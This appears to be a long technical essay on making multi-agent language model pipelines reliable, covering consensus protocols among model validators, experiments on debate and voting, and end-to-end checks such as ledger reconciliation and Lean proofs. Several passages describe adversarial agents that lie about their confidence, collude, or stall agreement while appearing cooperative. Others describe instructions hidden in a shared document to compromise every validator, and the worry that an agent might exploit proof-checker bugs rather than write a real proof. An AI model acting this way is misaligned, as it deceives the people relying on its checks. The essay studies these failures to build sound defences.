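The single-model quorum was no safer than a single agent, which fits the limit on copies. The mixed quorum approved only about 2 of 600 unsafe proposals, but diversity does not explain all of the improvement. The single-model quorum used a compact model, whereas the mixed one could draw on two frontier models. The mixed quorum also had vetoes, and without them its rate of unsafe approvals rose to 3.7%. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates, so real changes may be harder to judge. In a simulation where the validators' failures were fully correlated, the mixed quorum approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

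These rates measure how often a whole panel was wrong, not how many of its members endorsed each false result, so they don't provide *e* or *u*. Estimating *e* would require giving the panel results known to be false and counting the endorsements for each. If none received more than two endorsements, about 60 false results would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of false results receive more than two. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000. A reader that errs on 2% of its jobs would need 150,000 jobs to produce that many natural errors. Planted errors are quicker to collect, but validators may find them easier to spot.

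The estimate also goes out of date, so He and Yu recommend measuring again whenever a model, prompt, tool or document source changes, and typically every 30 days even if nothing has changed. Measuring this often is a lot of work for a weekly report, but it could be reasonable for a system that approves thousands of similar payments a day.

### Where agreement protocols still help

A company that runs all its agents through one trusted orchestrator rarely needs a Byzantine protocol. The orchestrator can save the reader agent's figure once and give the same record to the analyst and the writer, which prevents the split at the start of this section's example. But the record should hold a typed number rather than a sentence, because two models can interpret a sentence such as "revenue was 300 (280)" differently. Lamport and colleagues point out a similar problem in hardware, where two processors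 can read a weak signal on the same wire differently.

The protocol is more useful when no single party can be trusted to keep the record, such as when several companies' agents jointly approve a payment or when an attacker might control one of the machines. With four validators and a quorum of three, one compromised validator can't force through a false result or block a correct one, as long as the other three judge correctly. Signed votes also provide a record of who approved what. But if an attacker hides instructions in a document that every validator reads, all four may be compromised at once, and the assumption that at most one validator is faulty no longer holds.

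Requiring unanimity instead gives up this protection against blocking. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), a study of approval rules for software development with AI agents, tested panels of five validators. When three of the five approved everything, a unanimous panel still passed only 2.2% of bad work, and with four it passed 14.8%. But a single validator that always raised a blocking objection stopped all the good work under every rule the study tried. In He and Yu's terms, setting *q* = *N* violates the liveness condition as soon as *f* is 1.

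All these guarantees also require the correct participants to follow the protocol exactly. Ordinary software can do that, but a model that has only been given the rules in a prompt may not. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that groups of language model agents can fail to agree even when they meet the 3*f* + 1 requirement.

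## Experiments in which agents try to agree

Several experiments leave the agreeing to the models themselves, which exchange answers, weigh each other's arguments and decide when to stop.

### A game with no wrong answers

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests agents on about the easiest version of this task. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group has to agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

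Agents running the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of games, even with no faulty agents present. A group of simple programs that each picked the lowest number received would agree after one exchange. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of games and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded in 46.6% of games, compared with 33.3% for groups of 16. Mentioning in the prompt that faulty agents might be present cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

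Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight sound ones and instructed the faulty agents to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. A single faulty agent made the success rate collapse. Nearly all the failures were stalls, in which time ran out. Games seldom stopped with the sound agents holding different numbers, or a number that none of them had started with. Most of these failures were therefore loud, so a pipeline could pass them to a person.

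The stopping rule explains some of the stalls. Stopping takes two thirds of the votes, which is eight in a group of twelve. If four of the twelve are faulty, one sound agent that hesitates to vote to stop can keep the game going. The faulty agents had less freedom than Byzantine ones, since they had to send everyone the same message.

The loud failures in this study may not generalize to other groups of agents. Any starting number is acceptable in this game, so the agents cannot agree on a falsehood. But three readers discussing this year's revenue could quickly agree on last year's figure of 280 million and stop on time. The study also used only two small models from one family and one strategy for the faulty agents.

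### CP-WBFT: weighting answers by confidence

When a question has a right answer, a protocol can use more information than the number of votes. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose CP-WBFT, a "weighted Byzantine fault tolerant" protocol with three steps:

1. Each agent answers the question, and its answer receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
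2. Each agent compares its score with its neighbours' scores and adopts a neighbour's answer if that answer has a higher one.
3. The group accepts the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

In one version, the agent states its confidence. In the other, a probe estimates it from the activations the model produced while writing the answer.

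The main test had seven agents, six of them faulty. With the internal probe, the group chose the right answer every time on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse the right requests. With stated confidence, it was right on 90% to 100% of the mathematics problems but only 20% to 40% of the XSTest questions, depending on which agents could communicate. The classical bound requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* faults, or 19 participants for six faults.

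The result is consistent with the bound, which covers arbitrary behaviour. The six "Byzantine" agents ran a weaker model but were still trying to answer correctly. In the probe test, they ran Llama 3 8B and the sound agent ran Llama 3.1 8B. They did not coordinate, lie about their confidence or send different messages to different recipients. Copies of one model can still make the same mistake, but that is a common-mode failure rather than a coordinated attack.

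The probe also supplied information that votes do not contain. Zheng and colleagues trained it on answers already marked right or wrong, and on test data it told the two apart about 85% of the time in mathematics and 93% to 95% on safety questions. If six agents voted for a wrong answer and one for the right answer, a rule that only counts votes would choose the wrong one. CP-WBFT succeeds because it has a fairly good answer checker, which requires labelled data and access to the internals of every agent's model.

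The ten questions per task were also favourable, because they were chosen to separate the strong model from the weak one. In the probe test, exactly one in seven initial answers was right, as would happen if the strong agent were always right and the weak ones always wrong. In the mathematics test with stated confidence, 59% to 70% of the initial answers were right, so on average four or five of the seven agents started with the correct answer. A plain majority vote might have done nearly as well on that test.

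The third step of the protocol has a more serious weakness. Because average confidence outranks the number of supporters, a lying agent that reports full confidence can prevail over six agents that are right. The same rule lets one confident agent that is right prevail over six that are wrong.

### Self-Anchored Consensus: the receiver does the scoring

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested CP-WBFT against such a liar, an agent that returned a weak model's responses and always reported a confidence of 1.0. Their own protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), ignores the sender's claims about its own reliability. If each agent has to tolerate up to *F* unreliable neighbours, SAC works as follows:

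1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores every answer it receives, using its own model.
4. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the *F* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
5. It revises its answer in light of the remaining ones and scores the result.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The network also needs enough connections that it cannot split into groups with no contact when each agent discards *F* messages. With *n* agents and *T* rounds, the protocol takes *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls, or 91 for the seven agents and six rounds in the experiments.

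The table shows how the strong agents' accuracy changed when every agent could communicate with every other. Four strong agents worked with two weaker ones and one liar in the first three tests, and with three liars in the last.

| Test | Strong model | Accuracy with CP-WBFT | Accuracy with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
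| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

SAC limited the damage well, but the test favoured it because the lying agent relied mainly on a false confidence score, which SAC does not use. An agent that argued persuasively for a wrong answer would be a harder test. SAC also depends on each agent recognising good answers, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard the answers that would correct it.

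In the last row, a majority vote before any discussion would have been more accurate than either protocol. It would have scored 100%, because four of the seven agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and started with the right answer to every problem. Discussion did help weaker models. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, SAC raised the accuracy of agents running Qwen2.5-1.5B from 42% to 55%, and of agents running the stronger Qwen3-4B from 68% to 72%.

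### DecentLLMs: a median of scores instead of a leader

In some protocols a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. A faulty leader then forces the group to start again, and a mediocre proposal can pass even if another agent has a better one. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, remove the leader and separate the agents that answer from those that judge:

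1. Worker agents answer the question in parallel, without seeing each other's answers.
2. Evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them into a geometric median for each answer.
4. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

If A₁, A₂ and so on are the evaluators' lists of five scores for one answer, the geometric median is the point *z* with the smallest total distance to them, that is, the *z* that minimises

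‖*z* − A₁‖ + ‖*z* − A₂‖ + … .

Like an ordinary median, the method's result moves little when a few values are extreme. In Jo and Park's example, eight sound evaluators each gave the winning answer a total of between 66 and 100 points, and a faulty one gave it zero. The plain average of all nine totals is 78.9, while the method gave 88.2.

DecentLLMs chose the correct answer to 71 of 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting. But Jo and Park modelled those two baselines by assuming that they would accept an answer about a third of the way or halfway down the evaluators' ranking. The comparison therefore mainly shows that answers near the top of the ranking are right more often than those in the middle. It leaves out a majority vote among the workers and giving the questions directly to an evaluator, although the evaluators included OpenAI's o3 and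 Gemini 2.5 Pro and the workers were open models with at most 27 billion parameters.

Jo and Park tested resistance to collusion on one question. Faulty evaluators colluded by giving full marks to a faulty worker's answer and zero to all others. With eight sound evaluators, a right answer won against six colluders but lost against seven, even though sound evaluators were still the majority. A sound majority keeps the median score from moving arbitrarily far, but a small move can change a ranking, especially if the sound evaluators disagree. The faulty worker's answer was fairly easy to spot, since Jo and Park made such answers by inserting advertisements and altering numbers at random.

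### How much of debate's gain comes from voting

DecentLLMs has its workers answer independently, while SAC has agents read each other's answers and revise their own. This kind of revision, usually called multi-agent debate, often outperforms a single agent. But a debate normally ends with a vote, and the vote alone could explain the improvement.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by running five copies of one model on seven benchmarks. It tested three debate formats, each with two, three and five rounds. The last column shows the variant, out of these nine, that did best on average.

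| Model | Single agent | Vote of five, no discussion | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

On average, voting therefore accounted for all of debate's gain, and discussion reduced it. For Qwen, this loss came from one benchmark of simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the debate variant that did best overall scored 76%. Without that benchmark, both methods score about 73% for Qwen, while voting still leads by about two points for Llama.

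Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent adds one to a count whenever a peer gives that answer. Suppose every agent gives 60% weight to the right answer. An agent's peers then choose the right answer 60% of the time on average, so its counts are expected to grow in the same proportion and its expected weight stays at 60%. This makes the weight a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Discussion can raise or lower an individual agent's weight on the right answer, but it does not make agents more accurate on average. A vote among five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time is right 68% of the time if there are only two possible answers.

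The key assumption is that agents count their peers' answers without judging the arguments. If sound arguments persuade agents more often than faulty ones, the weight on the right answer should rise, which is the purpose of debate. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, so the assumption fits these small models fairly well. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, debate reached about 83% accuracy with Qwen, so agents in ordinary debate find many right answers but also abandon many.

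Some debates did beat voting. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. Results are less consistent for teams that mix models. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three benchmarks. Debate was less accurate than an immediate vote in 21 of the 30 cases. The largest loss was 12 points, for a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents on the general knowledge test MMLU. The largest gain was 5.6 points, on the same test, for the team with one agent from each model.

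### Corrections, new errors and second thoughts

An agent that changes its answer after a discussion may have learned from its peers, or it might have changed the answer anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five GPT-4o agents on MMLU-Pro. On questions where the agents disagreed, they changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered without seeing any other answers.

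Hao and colleagues then looked at the agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. When these agents saw only their peers' answers, 29% switched to one of them. The switches corrected 349 wrong answers, made 295 right answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316 cases, so discussion corrected somewhat more errors than it introduced.

The surplus did not carry over to the group's final answers. Across all 4,900 questions, the first vote was right 76.2% of the time. A vote after private reconsideration was right 77.35% of the time, and so was a vote after the agents had read each other's full reasoning. Compared with private reconsideration, discussion changed 107 of the group's answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

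Whether an agent ended up right depended heavily on how many of its peers were right. In another test, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control what each agent saw.

| Peers with the right answer | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

Discussion is therefore most reliable when a vote would also have produced the right answer. When only one agent has the right answer, a vote would miss it, and discussion seldom helps because that agent seldom persuades the others.

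### What discussion does to independence

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how similar the answers in a team become. Their main measure of effective team size is an effective number of different answers: a team that splits evenly between two answers counts as two, and a unanimous team as one. They found that a single formula fits teams of *N* agents closely:

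effective team size = *N* / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*^(−β)).

This is the earlier formula for the effective number of votes, with *cN*^(−β) in place of the error correlation φ. If β is zero, the effective size cannot exceed 1/*c*. If β is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing as the team grows, but more slowly.

On GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics problems with free-form answers, the fitted curve gives 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B an effective size of about 4.7 before any discussion and about 1.8 after two rounds of debate. When each agent instead revised its answer twice without seeing its peers' work, the effective size was about 6. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Hard, debating teams had an effective size of only about 1.2, but the agents' first answers were already just as uniform, so discussion did not cause the uniformity.

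A low effective size isn't necessarily bad, since 30 agents that all find the right answer also count as one. Accuracy is the better test, and on GSM-Hard debate improved it no more than private revision did. Accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 18.2 points when agents revised alone and by 16.4 points when they debated. Mixing three model families raised the ceiling on effective size from about 1.8 to 2.9, which agrees with the earlier evidence that different models overlap less than copies of the same model do.

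The worst outcome for a pipeline that treats agreement as a sign of correctness is a unanimous wrong answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with private reflection over the same number of rounds, using three agents at a time and three small open models. Debate improved on the initial vote by about one percentage point for two models and by less for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after private reflection. In debates of up to twelve rounds, the three agents together provided little more information than one.

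### Deference to early and trusted answers

Batra and colleagues also tested whether agents weigh the arguments before they switch answers. They made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among the agents running Qwen3.5-9B that later changed their answer, 65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22% of those that changed their answer in private reflection. The reasoning that followed often only elaborated a choice the agent had already made. The peers' own reasoning did influence the agents, and a source described as having a good track record swayed them more easily than one with professional status. Trusting a track record is sensible if the record is real, but in an open system an attacker can invent one.

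In a sequential pipeline, the first agent has the most influence. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) passed invented credit applications through a chain of four agents with different roles, such as regulator and risk manager. They tried all 24 possible orders, keeping the applications and instructions the same. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did.

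Larger models deferred more. Agents using a 3-billion-parameter model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors, while agents using models with 70 billion or more parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. Copies of one model would often agree even without reading each other's work, so the agreement rate alone does not prove deference. The effect of the agents' order is stronger evidence of deference, because independent agents would decide the same way in any position.

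Letting the four agents decide separately removed the order effect. A fifth agent then combined their decisions, but when it ran on the small model, it approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. A fixed voting rule would avoid this particular failure.

### When agents should work alone first

The debate experiments support recording and counting each agent's answer before any discussion, at least when the agents do the same job from the same material. Letting each agent reconsider its answer privately may improve accuracy slightly with less compute than a debate.

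Discussion is better used only when the agents' first answers differ. Even then, a correct answer given by only one agent needs more than argument to support it. If two agents report revenue of 280 million and a third correctly reports 300 million, a debate will probably settle on 280 million. Requiring each agent to quote the passage and column heading behind its figure lets the others check it against the document. The software can leave names, confidence scores and the number of supporters out of the discussion, since none of these is evidence about the revenue.

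A critic may also accept the executor's answer before doing any work of its own if it reads that answer first. If it has the original question, it can solve the problem independently before comparing results, but this means doing the work twice.

Isolating agents is a disadvantage when they hold different information. One agent might have the annual report and another a later correction to it, and neither could find the right figure alone. The debate experiments gave every agent the same question and no private documents, so their results are a poor guide to this situation. Here the agents would have to share their evidence, but each can still record what is in its own document before reading the others' conclusions.

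## Checking the final result end to end

Agreement among agents doesn't show that their answer is right. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why the decisive check belongs at the end of a process. Its main example is a program that moves a file from one computer to another.

### Moving a file without damaging it

Computer A reads the file from its disk and sends it over a network in packets, and computer B writes it to its own disk. The disk at A may return bad data, the software may copy the data incorrectly, a processor or memory may have a brief fault, the network may lose or change packets, and either computer may crash partway through.

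A designer could strengthen every step. But preventing copying mistakes would take programs without bugs, and the designer did not write all of the programs involved. Saltzer and colleagues propose checking the outcome instead:

1. Computer A stores a checksum with the file. This is a number computed from the contents, long enough that damage will almost certainly change it.
2. The computers transfer the file in the ordinary way.
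3. Computer B reads the finished copy back from its disk and computes the checksum again.
4. Computer A compares the two checksums. If they match, the transfer is complete, and if not, it starts again.

A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of the five threats, so the transfer program would still need the checksum for the other four. Once the program has the checksum, a better network only reduces the number of retries.

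Saltzer and colleagues describe how programmers at MIT relied on the network alone to protect their data. It used a checksum on every hop between gateways, but nothing protected data inside a gateway. One gateway began swapping two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. Source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted even though every hop had passed its check. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

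"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives an example from the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The network confirmed each message it delivered, but applications found this of little use because they needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, which only the receiving application could confirm. Similarly, an agent's "complete" status shows that a stage finished, not that its result is right.

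Checks along the way can still save work. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives whole 37% of the time, so it takes 2.7 attempts on average. A file of 1,000 packets would take about 23,000 attempts. Resending only the lost packets delivers the 1,000-packet file with about 1,010 packets in total. Saltzer and colleagues therefore treat reliability in the lower layers as a performance trade-off, not a requirement for correctness.

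### Reconciling the report with its sources

In the running example, the two ends are the company's documents and the finished report. The final check should take its figures from the text of the report, just as computer B reads the copy back from its disk. If it used the analyst's saved totals instead, it would miss any number the writer copied wrongly. It should compare the report's figures with the documents themselves, because the figures the reader extracted may already be wrong.

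Suppose the report gives this year's revenue as 280 million. A program looks up this year's entries for the four divisions in the company's ledger, adds 120, 80, 60 and 40 million, and gets 300 million. The totals differ by 20 million, so the program stops the report. This check works regardless of which agent made the mistake or how many others agreed with it.

The pipeline can then run again, but Saltzer and colleagues suggest treating two or more failures on the same file as a sign that part of the system needs repair. The same rule would suit a document that the reader misreads every time.

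The comparison with file transfer is imperfect because a report is supposed to differ from its sources. A checksum can test a whole file at once because a correct copy is identical to the original. With a report, ordinary code can compare the figures, but it can't easily judge whether "revenue held steady" describes them fairly.

This also weakens the claim that earlier checks only save work, which assumes a nearly perfect final check. If the final check catches 80% of the 59 wrong reports in 1,000, about 12 still get through. An assertion at the reader's handoff could stop some of those 12, making the delivered reports more accurate as well as saving work.

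### What each kind of check shares with the agents

A final check is most useful when it is unlikely to repeat the agents' mistakes. The table ranks six kinds of check, starting with the one that usually has the least in common with the agents. The order is a judgement and can change with the set-up.

| Check | What it may share with the agents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an external record, such as a bank statement | Very little, if the record comes from elsewhere | Errors in the record, and anything it does not cover |
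| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement of what to prove | A statement that differs from the intended one |
| Recomputation by ordinary code | The input figures and the choice of formula | Wrong inputs, or the right sum for the wrong question |
| Executed tests | The test writer's understanding of the task | Any behaviour that no test exercises |
| Review by a person | The documents and the wording of the report | Errors that look plausible, especially when time is short |
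| Review by another model | Documents, instructions and often training data | Mistakes that both models tend to make |

Where a check gets its information matters more than what kind of check it is. Code that recomputes the total from the ledger tests both the reader and the analyst, but code that starts from the reader's figures tests only the analyst. Tests lose much of their value when the model that wrote the program also writes them, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both the program and the tests.

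Human review is preferable to model review because different models often make the same mistakes. But people can also miss errors in polished text, as they did for weeks with the faulty weekly review in Wu's study.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has some of the strongest final checks. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small component called the kernel checks every proof against the rules of logic. A model can guess and make false starts while looking for a proof, but Lean rejects the final version if any step doesn't follow, so the failure is loud.

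OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics results included work both with and without this check. It consisted of 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. A reader's mistake spreads through a pipeline in much the same way.

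None of the three had a Lean proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of selected results, quotes the release's own notes as warning that some results without formal proofs could have issues.

The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that Lean prevents errors. All three came from a single mistake, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a mistake in a random paper would have had a better than even chance of being in one without Lean code. The way Lean works is a much better reason for confidence, because its kernel would reject a formal version of any step that a sign error had invalidated.

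### The gap between the formal and the intended statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A plausible Lean version states that the two sides differ for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

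People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone corrects the example by requiring *a* to be greater than 0 but accidentally also requires it to be less than 1. No whole number meets both conditions, so the statement is trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but the proof would establish nothing about Fermat's theorem.

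The code can also prove a different result from the one in the paper's title. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could still think the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

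An expert in Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, but some formal statements depend on a lot of code. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are part of that code. The strongest evidence that the statement is right, in Xena's view, is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistake in one of the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

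The written proof may need its own check too. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes proving a correctly stated theorem in Lean from faithfully translating a written argument into Lean. It shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof is enough to establish that the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement is right, but someone who wants to reuse the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked it.

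Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. This doesn't prevent an expert from settling what a particular theorem means.

The proof checker is also software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

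Lean's developers responded by combining separate checkers with formal verification. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with four additional kernels. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that its method is consistent, which rules out a class of programming mistakes. A bug in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause a wrong result, so the developers translated it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. The two versions run on different compilers, which are very unlikely to have the same bug. In ordinary N-version programming, nobody has proved that the shared method is right. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

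In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object that automated proofs do not solve the problem of specification, and that a flood of manuscripts uses up the limited attention of the people who have to make sense of them. Machine checking greatly reduces how much people must read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines. Compiling it required a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to the Xena post, but did not require a person to follow each step. But DeMillo and Lipton are right that people still have to examine the statement, and that someone can know a theorem is true without understanding why.

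The reconciliation program for the business report has a specification too. If its rule selects last year's ledger entries, it will approve the wrong figure of 280 million every time. Someone who knows what the report is for should therefore write that rule, or at least read it, rather than leave it to the agents whose work it tests.

### Code that passes its tests and is still insecure

Software tests are a weaker final check because each one covers only the inputs its author thought of. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* studied what this means for security. Seven agent frameworks, four with several agents and three with a single one, each attempted 150 programming tasks in which they had to write secure code or repair a known weakness. All of them used GPT-4o-mini. After discarding 20 failed runs, the researchers had 1,030 traces, and they checked the resulting code at four levels:

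1. It had to be free of syntax errors.
2. It had to pass the available functional tests.
3. A program called Bandit scanned it for known security problems.
4. A scoring rule estimated how easily an attacker could exploit it, for example by looking for places where user input reaches a dangerous command.

Code that passed the first two levels but failed at least one of the other two was a candidate for a silent failure. Manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 candidates, so about a third were false alarms. A second researcher independently coded 35 cases, and agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.71.

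The 170 failures make up 16.5% of the traces, but this is not a general failure rate. The researchers chose the tasks partly to find more examples of certain failures, and GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models. They also reviewed only code that the automatic checks had flagged, so they may have missed other vulnerabilities.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agents left out a defence the task required. In another 36, they included a defence an attacker could get around, and in 52 they added a new vulnerability. The most common mistake was to leave a dangerous function in place while changing the code around it. In one task, a program built a system command from user input, so an attacker could inject commands. The agent renamed some variables and limited the length of the input but kept the dangerous call. The code still passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

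The study also traced how omissions passed from agent to agent. One task was to write a program that opens files at a user's request. Such a program has to confine users to a permitted folder, because a file name containing "../" can otherwise lead to files elsewhere on the computer. The planner divided the job into reading the file and formatting the reply, and did not mention the restriction. The engineer followed the plan and attached the user's file name to the folder's path without checking that the resulting path stayed inside the folder. The reviewer confirmed that the program had all the planned functions and approved it.

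Most omissions in the multi-agent systems began in this way, before any agent had written code.

| Where the flaw first appeared | Missing defence | Incomplete defence | New vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 22 | 9 | 0 |
| Design | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Code, with no review stage | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Of the 54 missing defences, 44 were first omitted in the plan or the design. A reviewer who compares the code only with the plan cannot notice them. The end-to-end check would have to start from the original request and test what an attacker might do, for example by asking for a file outside the permitted folder and confirming that the program refuses.

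The researchers report that reviewer agents rarely flagged the problem in the confirmed cases. We can't infer from this how often reviewers catch vulnerabilities in general, because the 170 flaws in the study all survived to the final code. Any flaw that a reviewer found and the engineer fixed would have been left out.

Multi-agent systems accounted for 115 of the failures. They failed in roughly 19% of their traces, compared with 12% for single agents. Much of the difference comes from new vulnerabilities. Two frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, also produced configuration files and other supporting material that nobody had asked for, and some of the new vulnerabilities were in those files. A final check therefore has to cover everything the pipeline delivers.

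Running the task again in another framework would often have given the same result. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of vulnerability, and these make up 107 of the 170 cases. The frameworks shared a model, which may be why, but they also received the same tasks and nearly the same prompts.

### Software independence

Election engineers have a precise term for what a final check should achieve. In 2006, the cryptographer Ron Rivest and John Wack of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed that voting systems should be *software-independent*, meaning that an undetected error in a system's software cannot cause an undetectable error in the election's outcome.

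A voting machine that stores votes only in its own memory fails this test. If its software records some votes for the wrong candidate, the faulty record is the only evidence of what voters chose. A scanner that counts paper ballots can pass, because even if its software has the same bug, officials can count the ballots by hand and discover that the totals differ.

The definition requires only that the evidence exist outside the software. The software can still be wrong and the error can still go unnoticed, so officials have to count some of the paper.

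The same test can apply to a pipeline if "software" includes the agents. An undetected mistake by an agent should not be able to cause an undetectable mistake in the report. For the pipeline to pass, the company has to keep the original documents where the agents can't change them, and someone must be able to compare the report with them without relying on an agent's summary. A link from each figure to a page and table cell makes the comparison quicker but can't replace it, because the reader agent could link to the wrong column.

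A pipeline that discards the documents and keeps only the reader's extracted figures does not meet the standard, however many models review the report. A pipeline also fails the standard if its reviewers see only the plan and the finished work and nobody keeps the original request. A Lean proof does well by this standard because anyone with the file can run it through a different checker.

Spot checks can reveal that a pipeline makes errors but miss most of the wrong reports. If 59 of 1,000 reports are wrong and an auditor compares 50 random ones with the documents, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong report, but on average will find only 3 of the 59. A sample of ballots can support an election's single overall result, but a pipeline produces a separate result for each customer or each week, so checking a sample gives little evidence about whether any particular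 unsampled report is right.

### Results with no cheap check

A statement that the company faces no lawsuits is hard to check even with all the documents at hand, because someone has to search everything, whereas one passage is enough to confirm that a lawsuit exists. A search that uses the same keywords as the reader agent may also miss the same passage. In Gun's study of company filings, shared rules about which passages to read caused misses of this kind. A check on a negative statement should therefore use a different search method or, for the most important cases, the full documents.

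Next year's accounts will show whether a pipeline's revenue forecast was accurate, but the company has to act on the forecast before then. Keeping the forecasts and scoring them afterwards can still show whether to trust the pipeline with the next one.

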